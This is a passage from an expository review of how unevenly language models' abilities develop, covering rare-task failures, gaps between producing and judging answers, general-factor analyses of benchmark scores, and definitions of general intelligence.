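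This is strong evidence, because the researchers changed how likely the answers were and kept the task the same. Their estimates of each task's frequency are less certain, since they come from a public collection of web text and GPT-4's training data is secret. These estimates also don't explain why GPT-4 did worse with a shift of 13 than with 1 or 3. McCoy and colleagues also used plain prompts, and they claim that rare tasks are harder for models, not impossible.

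The models' tendency to produce likely text might also explain why they changed the male nurses in the Czech example to women, though that is a guess.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have mostly overcome the difficulty with rare tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with an early version of OpenAI's o1. It scored 99.9% on forming acronyms from second letters, compared with GPT-4's 3%. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. When lists were harder to sort, it also did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order, and it sometimes wrote much more before solving the rare version of a task than the common one.

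Current models are far better than o1 and would probably get nearly all of these items right. A preference for likely answers could still affect them on harder problems, or when they answer without much reasoning. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses the cipher to look for such preferences in small models. It gives the models random letters and asks which shift produced the letters. No shift is more plausible than another, so if a model consistently favours one, the preference must come from the model.

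*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers a more abstract theory, in which a model has learned the right answers at randomly scattered points and has to guess in between. Errors are small near a known point and large in the middle of a wide gap. More training adds points and shortens the average gap, but some wide gaps remain by chance. The theory is plausible, but the cipher results don't fit its simplest version. GPT-4 almost always failed at a shift of 2, which lies exactly between two shifts it could handle, so tasks that seem close together to people may not be close together for a model.

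### Producing an answer and recognising one

Most people can recognise a good summary before they can write one. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce good answers more easily than they learn to understand them. If g is a score for producing answers and u is a score for understanding them, their hypothesis for a given task is:

if g(person) = g(model), then u(person) − u(model) > ε

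A person who writes as well as a model should understand the material better than the model does, by a reasonably large margin.

"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, testing both writing an answer and choosing the right one from a list. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a news article when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when the wrong ones contained subtle errors. People remained accurate in both cases.

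The news summaries came from XSUM, whose official reference summaries are often unfaithful to the article. Some of the GPT-4 answers marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable. But people saw the same options and usually chose the official one, so unfaithful references probably explain only part of the difference.

West and colleagues also asked models about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. The researchers assumed that people would do even better with their own texts, but didn't test this.

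Later studies have found gaps in both directions. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests whether models can write convincingly as if from an earlier period, asked models to choose between the correct answer and a wrong one they had written themselves. All the reasoning models could reject their own wrong answers. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) used science questions that contained a mistake. When models were asked only to answer, GPT-4 alone noticed the mistake more than 30% of the time, but models noticed it much more often when the prompt hinted at it. Models similarly avoid some translation errors once someone points out the difficulty.

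Models seem to be worse at judging reasoning than at producing it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that a family of open reasoning models was much worse at spotting incorrect reasoning than at solving the same problems. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found the same in leading models. They took correct solutions to maths problems and spoiled the reasoning, for example by shuffling the steps or removing one, but kept the right answer.

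All nine models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. But o1 noticed the flaw in only 25.2% of the spoiled solutions, GPT-5 in 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which did best, in 83.4%. A group of 195 American adults solved 80.8% of their problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws.

The models often seem to work out the answer themselves and then accept flawed reasoning if its final answer matches theirs. Sun and colleagues tested this in four open models, using solutions that the models had accepted despite corrupted reasoning. They added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. The models changed their verdict in 51% to 87% of cases, so the correct answer had made them more likely to accept the flawed reasoning.

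The comparison with people is less convincing. The human participants saw only school-level problems, while the models also saw harder ones, on which they were worse at spotting flaws. Some of the flaws are also debatable. People were close to chance at noticing a missing step, and many teachers would accept a solution that skips one, although graders were told not to. Even so, a model that solves almost every problem but misses half of the flawed solutions differs greatly from a person who solves problems and spots flaws about equally well.

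The cause is still unknown. Sun and colleagues suspect it is training that rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, but they didn't test this. West and colleagues hypothesised that models learn to reproduce text and come to understand it only as far as understanding helps them do so, and that developers may favour writing skills because they are more valuable.

### Skills that a program can check

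Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model tries a maths problem or writes code, a program checks the result, and training adjusts the model to succeed more often. No program can reliably check whether a translated novel reads well, so this training might improve maths and coding much faster than literary translation.

The benefits of training are uneven even among checkable skills. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on one kind of problem raised scores on related problems by 6.3% in arithmetic and 11.7% in algebra. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that maths training made models better at puzzles but often worse at coding. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trained models to choose the best of several answers, found larger gains in maths than in code. The paper suggests that one reason is that checks on code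 are less reliable, since a program with a bug can pass a limited set of tests.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) also looked at open-ended requests. Rewarding models only for verifiably correct answers improved their open-ended writing up to a point, whatever requests they practised on. Further improvement needed a reward model, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. Training with a reward model on ordinary chat requests also improved maths and coding nearly as much as maths training did. Checkable rewards can therefore make a model more uneven, but developers could reduce this effect by using other rewards too.

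The models in that study had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and developers of leading models keep most details of their training secret, so it is still conjecture that checkable rewards explain the leading models' profiles. The timing partly fits. The research group Epoch AI found that its index of leading models' capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change came roughly when reasoning models and training with checkable rewards became important. But the index combines many skills, so we can't tell from it which ones improved faster.

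*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) argues more generally that abilities develop unevenly because training concentrates on some of them. It proves this for a mathematical model of learning, which makes the idea more precise but doesn't show how much of the unevenness in real systems it explains. Training on human preferences can also have uneven effects, and it made Tulu-3's summaries less faithful.

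### Are models becoming less jagged?

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. They first compare the model's score x on each task with the human average μ and standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z scores across tasks, with each score limited to a range such as −3 to 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. J is 0 for a model that is equally far above people on every task, and also for one that is equally far below them.

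One example of the method uses two of Google's models and two tests, a maths contest called AIME and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. On AIME, people averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z score was (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99.

| Model | z for maths | z for visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
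| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the newer model is less jagged, mainly because it is much better at visual puzzles. But Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an example, and two tests are far too few to describe a model's whole profile. The human baselines also differ, since the people who take the maths contest are unusually good at maths. Both models would have had higher z scores for maths if they had been compared with average adults.

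The tests also have maximum scores, which can make a model look less jagged than it is. The maximum of 15 in the maths contest gives a z score of 2.50, and a perfect score on the visual puzzles gives 1.57. A model with full marks on both would have an index of only 0.47, even if it were much better at maths than at visual puzzles. As models approach full marks, the index will tend to fall whether or not their abilities are becoming more even.

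Other studies show some gaps closing. GPT-4 was 73 points worse at making acronyms from second letters than from first letters, but for o1 the difference had almost disappeared. Claude Fable 5 was much better than o1 at noticing flawed reasoning. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) therefore recommends testing each new model on tasks that earlier models failed, though it notes that a model can still beat experts at one task and fail at a similar one.

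These examples don't show that models are becoming less jagged overall. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes the systematic study of jaggedness as still at an early stage. Researchers also tend to look for new failures once models overcome old ones. The Last Translation Benchmark, for example, deliberately collects texts that models translate badly. A fair measurement would need a broad set of tasks, chosen without regard to how well models do on them but difficult enough that the best models don't get full marks.

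## Does a model's skill at one task predict its skill at others?

A language model that outscores others on one test usually outscores them on other tests too, even though each model's abilities are uneven. Most researchers who have analysed the scores of dozens or hundreds of models have found that a single number for each model accounts for at least half of the differences in scores. This number helps to predict which of two models will do better at a new task, but not whether either will do better than people, because the calculation compares models only with one another.

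### The general factor in people

The idea that a model's skills at different tasks might be related comes from research on people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Those with strong verbal skills, for example, tend to have better memories and do better at spatial puzzles. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on such tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

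Psychologists summarise these correlations between test scores with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of them. In people, it typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance, or spread, in test scores.

The factor predicts how far people get in education and how well they do their jobs. Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another. But psychologists still disagree about the factor's cause. Some think it reflects one underlying property, such as the efficiency of the brain. Others think that each test draws on many small abilities, and that any two tests share some of them. A vocabulary test and a reading test both require knowledge of words, so their scores would correlate even if there were no general ability.

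### How to calculate the factor

The calculation is the same for models. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which has four steps:

1. Make a table with one row for each model and one column for each test.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting the models' average score on that test and dividing by the standard deviation. A model that is one standard deviation above the average model gets a 1, whether the test is easy or hard.
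3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. Find the weights, one for each test, that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). A model's total is its score on the general factor.

The variance of these totals, divided by the number of tests, is the share of the variance that the factor accounts for. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is:

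share = [ 1 + (K − 1) × r ] / K

One of Krakauer's analyses used five tests with an average correlation of 0.71, so the formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 77%, which matches what he found. For five uncorrelated tests, it gives 20%. A share based on only a few tests is therefore less impressive than the same share based on many.

Ilić and Gignac used a close relative of this method, factor analysis, which treats each test score as a sum:

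score = loading × factor + remainder

In factor analysis, a test's loading measures how closely scores on that test follow the factor. The remaining variation in scores comes from luck and from whatever is specific to that test. Principal component analysis doesn't separate out this remaining variation, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

### One factor or several?

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models released before February 2023: comprehension (which included summarising), reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next token). Scores for language modelling and reasoning had a correlation of only 0.22, which could easily be chance with so few models. Next-token prediction was therefore a poor guide to reasoning in this sample.

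Training models to follow instructions may explain some of this. Models trained this way scored higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, so improving one skill may have harmed another. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, though a second method designed for small samples produced much the same factors.

Later studies mostly found one dominant dimension. Ilić and Gignac expected four factors like those in people, covering reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but found a strong general factor and a weaker one that combined reading and knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, much higher than in people. One reason may be that models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired or bored, and longer tests give more reliable scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average was 0.63, still higher than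 in people.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a dominant dimension in the benchmark scores of models not yet trained to follow instructions. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they also worked out how scores on simple benchmarks related to performance on harder agent tasks, in which a model must take a series of actions. This relationship accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on those tasks. Programming scores were especially informative, so the prediction used more than a model's overall level.

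*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) again found a single factor. The table compares these analyses.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors (33%, 31% and 17%) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% by one component, 97% by three |
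| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* got a lower figure from a more varied set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The largest component accounted for about half the variance in scores. A smaller component separated Claude models from the rest. The Claude models of the time were relatively good at tasks such as operating a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced maths. This component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known interest in coding and agents.

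Models' scores on tests of different skills correlate almost as strongly as their scores on tests of the same skill. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This is good evidence for a broad common dimension, but it also makes a test's name a weaker guide to what the test measures. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that if two maths tests correlate no better with each other than with a history quiz, there is little evidence that they measure mathematical ability in particular.

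### An index of general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts this common dimension to practical use. Developers rarely test every model on the same benchmarks, and old benchmarks become useless once most models get nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

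expected score = σ( α × (C − D) )

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3. Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The formula gives a benchmark score of σ(3 × −0.23), or 33%, for GPT-4o and σ(3 × 0.65), or 88%, for GPT-5.

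A program estimates the values by starting every capability and difficulty at 0 and adjusting them until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models can be compared without being tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. According to Epoch AI, the public version now uses 41 benchmarks. On its scale, which has no maximum, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

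Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities, but their index, which combines many benchmarks, predicts some results well. They used it to predict models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the index explained 85% of the variation in time horizons. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%. Combining many tests therefore usually gives a better prediction than relying on one.

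The index also doesn't seem to depend much on the exact choice of benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the index and a measure built from a different set of benchmarks, across 118 model versions.

A model can still be better or worse at a particular skill than its general score predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software and maths. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes a separate index for each profession or field, such as law or finance. Each index weights capabilities by how often the work requires them, to show which model is most useful for a job rather than to find a common factor.

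### Five models that beat people at translation and lose at planning

None of these correlations measures how models compare with people. Suppose five models and 50 bilingual office workers take a translation test and a planning test, both marked out of 100.

| | Translation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 20 |
| Model B | 84 | 25 |
| Model C | 86 | 30 |
| Model D | 88 | 35 |
| Model E | 90 | 40 |
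| Average office worker | 80 | 70 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, and every two extra points for translation go with five more for planning. The correlation is therefore exactly 1, and a general factor accounts for all of the variance. Yet all five models score above the average office worker at translation and far below at planning.

The correlation doesn't depend on the human scores. Standardising subtracts the models' average on each test from their scores, so Model A gets −1.41 on both tests, even though it is 2 points above the office workers on one and 50 below on the other. If every model's planning score rose by 55 points, all five would beat the office workers, and the correlation would still be 1.

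Adding the average office worker as a sixth test-taker changes the correlation from 1 to −0.30. The strong relationship among the models doesn't extend to people, who have a different balance of skills.

A high correlation among models makes it possible to predict a model's score on one test from its score on another. A new model that scored 92 for translation would probably score about 45 for planning. Comparing it with people still requires a human score on the planning test, and 45 would be well below the office workers' score. If the pattern continued, a model would need to score 102 for translation to match them at planning, which is above the maximum of 100.

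A high value on Epoch AI's index doesn't by itself show that a model beats people at everything the index covers. Epoch publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, and anyone can compare the score with the benchmark's human baseline.

### Why models' scores rise together

Models may do well on many tests at once for reasons other than a shared underlying ability. Many published models are slightly altered copies of others, so a sample of hundreds may contain far fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates and models that had been withdrawn. Two larger, less strictly filtered samples gave much the same results, so near-duplicates probably didn't create the factor they found. But competing companies also train their models on much of the same web text, and no filter can remove that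 similarity.

Release dates also inflate the correlations, because newer models do better than older ones on almost everything. In the same way, shoe size would correlate with reading ability among children aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and read better. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the main component still accounted for most of the variance, though its share fell from 90% to 77%.

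Differences in model size also raise the correlations between tasks. Kearns analysed 19 sets of reasoning problems and found an average rank correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he adjusted for the number of parameters. In his simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. He argues that this factor was largely a proxy for size, although size explained only 47% of the differences in it. When he rescaled the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship, the factor split into two large ones and a smaller one, even when he left size out of the analysis. How dominant a general factor looks therefore depends partly on how researchers scale the scores.

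Whether to make these adjustments depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know if a large 2026 model will beat a small 2023 one at most tasks can use the unadjusted correlation, because the differences in age and size are part of the reason to expect the newer model to do better. The adjusted correlation is a better guide when comparing two models of similar size from the same month.

Krakauer also argues that models have become more specialised. The main component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the next six months. Each group contained only seven models, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

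He also found that after he removed the main component, the correlations between tests were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He suggests that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But removing the component would itself produce much of this pattern. The remaining parts of a model's scores must roughly cancel out, so a model that is above its own general level on some tests has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even without any real trade-off.

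The choice of tests affects the factor too. All 12 of Ilić and Gignac's tests used text, and several were school or university exams. Their two history tests correlated at 0.97. They also dropped some questions because models that scored higher on the rest of the test were no more likely to answer them correctly. This is normal practice for tests designed for people, but it may have made the tests more alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its own strong factor partly as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. A new benchmark that correlates highly with the others may add little information, much as the Remote Associates Test mostly reflects models' general capability.

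Skills may also correlate because developers work on many of them at once. Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and can train models on similar problems. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations of the common dimension. In a "deep" world, improving a single underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would be similar in both worlds.

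In the deep world, a model that translates better should also be better at tasks no developer has thought about, while in the contingent world it should be better only at tasks its developer also worked on. Epoch AI takes the unusual profile of Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world. A small model can also outscore a far more capable one on the Divergent Association Task, which developers have little commercial reason to train for, and this supports the same view. Both views are probably partly right, because Ruan and colleagues could hardly have predicted GPT-4's performance so well if nothing carried over between tasks.

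Even if a deep factor underlies models' test scores, it may not be the one found in people. Ilić and Gignac call theirs "artificial general ability" instead of intelligence because it may reflect what models have learned more than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which none of their tests measured well. If an applicant translates contracts well, an employer can reasonably assume from long experience of people that she can also organise a meeting. Correlations between models' test scores don't justify making the same assumption about a model.

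### What a summarisation or translation score can predict

Burnell and colleagues' 2023 study included two summarisation tests, so it gives some idea of how well summarising predicts other skills. The table shows the correlation (r) between scores on one of them, XSUM, and scores on other tests. The last column gives an estimate of how often the better summariser in a pair of models would also do better on the other test, compared with 50% by chance. The estimate is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

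| Other test | Correlation with XSUM | Better summariser also wins |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.88 | 84% |
| Questions about books and film scripts | 0.84 | 82% |
| Summarising CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.72 | 76% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 0.64 | 72% |
| Predicting the next token | 0.55 | 69% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.41 | 63% |
| Law school admission questions (LSAT) | 0.15 | 55% |

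A good XSUM score was strong evidence that a model would also be good at answering questions about a text, but weak evidence that it would be good at maths. XSUM scores predicted scores on reading questions better than they predicted scores on the other summarisation test, perhaps because the reference summaries in both summarisation tests were so unreliable.

These figures are rough because, with 29 models, the true correlation with maths could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.7. The models are also very old, and many may have been close to guessing on the law school questions, which would hide any relationship. Current models could show a different pattern.

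There is less evidence about translation, because none of the three early studies tested it. Scores on other kinds of benchmark are highly correlated, so it is likely that, among general-purpose models of very different strength, the better translator is usually better at most other language tasks too. A large difference in translation scores is therefore a reasonable first guide to which model to try for summarising reports.

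A model's skill at one task is a much less reliable guide to its skill at others when the models being compared are of similar strength. In Ho and colleagues' late 2025 estimates, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, less than half the leading models' gain in a year. If one of them translates slightly better than another, that may be because its developer used more multilingual text, which would be little evidence of how well it plans or does maths.

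Skill at one task also fails to predict skill at others when a system is specialised. Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get a low index value even if they are very capable in their own field. The European Parliament's model beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 at translating EU legislation, but that is no reason to expect it to be better at programming.

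## Does superiority at narrow tasks show general superhuman competence?

A language model that translates better than a professional is not necessarily more capable in general, because a person needs broad abilities to become a good translator and a machine may not. This doesn't show that today's models are narrow, however. By late 2026 there was better evidence of their breadth than superiority at a single task, and much of the remaining disagreement was about what "general" means.

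### From one task to general ability

The tempting inference goes like this:

1. A model scores higher than a stated group of people at a task, such as translating news articles.
2. People who are that good at the task usually have high general ability.
3. So the model has high general ability.

The first premise is true of some tasks and some groups of people. The second is roughly true, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated and false premise, that whatever connects the task with general ability in people also connects them in the model.

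Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses chess to explain why a machine's skill at a narrow task doesn't show general ability. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other skills. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed that a program would need these abilities to master the game. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and its methods were useless for anything except similar board games.

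A pocket calculator is an even simpler example, since it beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The closest equivalent among language tasks is the short program that beat people and language models on the Divergent Association Task by picking nouns with distant meanings from a list.

Skill at a task is still some evidence of general ability in a machine, but much weaker evidence than it is in a person. Bayes' rule shows why:

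odds after seeing the skill = odds before × P(skill | general ability) / P(skill | no general ability)

Suppose one in five job applicants has high general ability, so the odds are 1 to 4, and suppose these people are 20 times as likely as the others to translate contracts well. If an applicant translates contracts well, the odds that they have high general ability become 20 × 1/4, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. Now suppose the applicant is a machine, with the same starting odds. A specialised system trained on millions of translated contracts could do nearly as well as a general one, so a general system might be only 1.25 times as likely to translate them well. Good translation would then raise the probability of high general ability from 20% to 24%.

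The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is a fruit, but it wouldn't be if many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit.

There is also direct evidence that models don't share the human pattern of abilities. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six models parts of a standard intelligence test for adults, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 99.9th percentile for verbal comprehension but only the 10th for perceptual reasoning, which includes spotting what is missing from a picture. Such a gap would be extraordinary in a person. The other five models, including GPT-4o, scored below the 1st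 percentile for perceptual reasoning. The models could have read about the test in training, which may have inflated their verbal scores, but the gap between verbal and perceptual scores is far too large for that to explain all of it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised a related mistake, which he called the first-step fallacy and credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying. Early AI researchers treated a program's impressive result as the first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus replied that climbing a hill is no reason to expect to reach the sky. He was objecting to forecasts about a field of research, while the chess example concerns what a finished system can do. His objection also doesn't rule out that some early successes are real steps towards general intelligence, and language models have progressed much further than early programs did.

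### Do many narrow wins add up?

Deep Blue could only play chess, but a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and prove theorems. This suggests a stronger argument, that a model which beats people at enough different tasks must have general ability.

Outperforming people at many narrow tasks does not by itself show general competence. A collection of a hundred specialised programs, each better than people at its own task, would beat people at all hundred and be useless at any other. A language model is quite different from such a collection, since it uses one network for every task and can often handle requests that nobody prepared it for. But evidence of that ability has to come from unfamiliar tasks, because the collection would do just as well on the original hundred.

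How much a list of wins shows depends on how the tasks got onto it. If researchers drew n tasks at random from everything people do, a model that fails at a share f of all tasks would pass all n with this probability:

P(no failures) = (1 − f)ⁿ

A model that fails at 5% of tasks would have a 4.6% chance of passing 60 in a row (0.95⁶⁰). Sixty straight successes would therefore be good evidence that a model fails at less than 5% of the tasks people do.

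Real benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks. Researchers favour tasks that are easy to score, and developers know most of the tasks in advance and can train for them. Chollet describes such training as "buying" skill with data. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and then beat top human players at a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

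Adding up performance on separate tasks also leaves out how the tasks connect. Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that most jobs require people to understand how different tasks relate and to adapt as things change. For example, a translator may notice that two clauses of a contract contradict each other, decide whether this is a mistake or a trap, and phone the client. A test that consists of translating a given text doesn't measure these abilities.

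### What would count as general?

How much a model's wins over humans show about its general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined. Beating professional translators, for example, counts quite differently under three influential definitions.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Measuring it requires accounting for what was built into the system, how much experience it had, and how far the new task differs from that experience. On this view, no ordinary task can demonstrate intelligence, however well a system does it. Translating Finnish well after reading billions of Finnish words would count for little compared with learning to translate a language from a short grammar and a few hundred sentences.

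To measure this, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. The puzzles rely only on basic knowledge that he thinks people have from birth or early childhood, and they are meant to be new to whoever takes the test.

Learning efficiency may not be the right thing to measure. Comments on Daily Nous quote the objection that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who needed one year. This is a good objection if the question is how well someone plays chess, but a weaker one if the question is how well they would play a game nobody has played before, because they would have no years of practice to draw on.

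Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose to measure results. Their framework, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), rates how well a system performs and how many tasks it can do at that level. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, one of the framework's principles is to judge capabilities and ignore the processes behind them, which is almost the opposite of Chollet's approach. It has these levels of performance:

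| Level | What the system must match or beat |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | nothing |
| 1. Emerging | an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50% of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | everyone |

Each of these levels has a narrow and a general version. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) classes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", and the general-purpose models of about 2024 as only "Emerging AGI". The same model could therefore be rated expert at translation but only emerging overall, so the framework doesn't treat success at a narrow task as general competence.

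Its weak point is that it classes every system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division and proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Their scale seems better suited to language models, which are plainly broader than AlphaGo even if they are not fully general.

The third definition is the most detailed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing a century of human test results, and makes each worth 10% of the total score. A system with full marks on all ten counts as an AGI.

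| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
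| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

This scoring system gives no extra credit for superhuman skill. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading and writing, so better summaries couldn't have raised its score. The system doesn't test translation, and its tests are in English. Word association would count only towards the fluency part of memory retrieval, where GPT-5 had 4 of the 6 available points. Superhuman performance at all three tasks would therefore have raised its score by at most 2 points.

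Many of the points GPT-5 missed were for abilities that few people consider achievements, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", hide these gaps. A model with no lasting memory can reread a very long transcript each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They consider these workarounds brittle and inefficient, and expected them to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

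People use workarounds too, and keeping notes doesn't count against a doctor. It seems fairer to credit a workaround for what it achieves. But a doctor who had to reread a patient's whole file to remember anything about them would struggle to do the job, so it is still useful to test memory separately.

The weights are also debatable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory of human abilities is independent of AI, but the people who adapt it for models choose the tests and weights. Someone who thinks reaction time has little to do with intelligence could reasonably give speed less than a tenth of the total weight.

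A total can also hide a complete failure. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and proposes a family of averages for the scores s₁ to s₁₀:

M(p) = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise uneven scores more. Suppose one system scores 60 on all ten abilities, and another scores 100 on six and 0 on four. Both average 60 at p = 1. At p = 0.5, the even system still gets 60, while the uneven one gets (6 × 10 / 10)² = 36.

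Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) as p goes from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7, and GPT-5's falls from 58 (one point above the original total) to 24.

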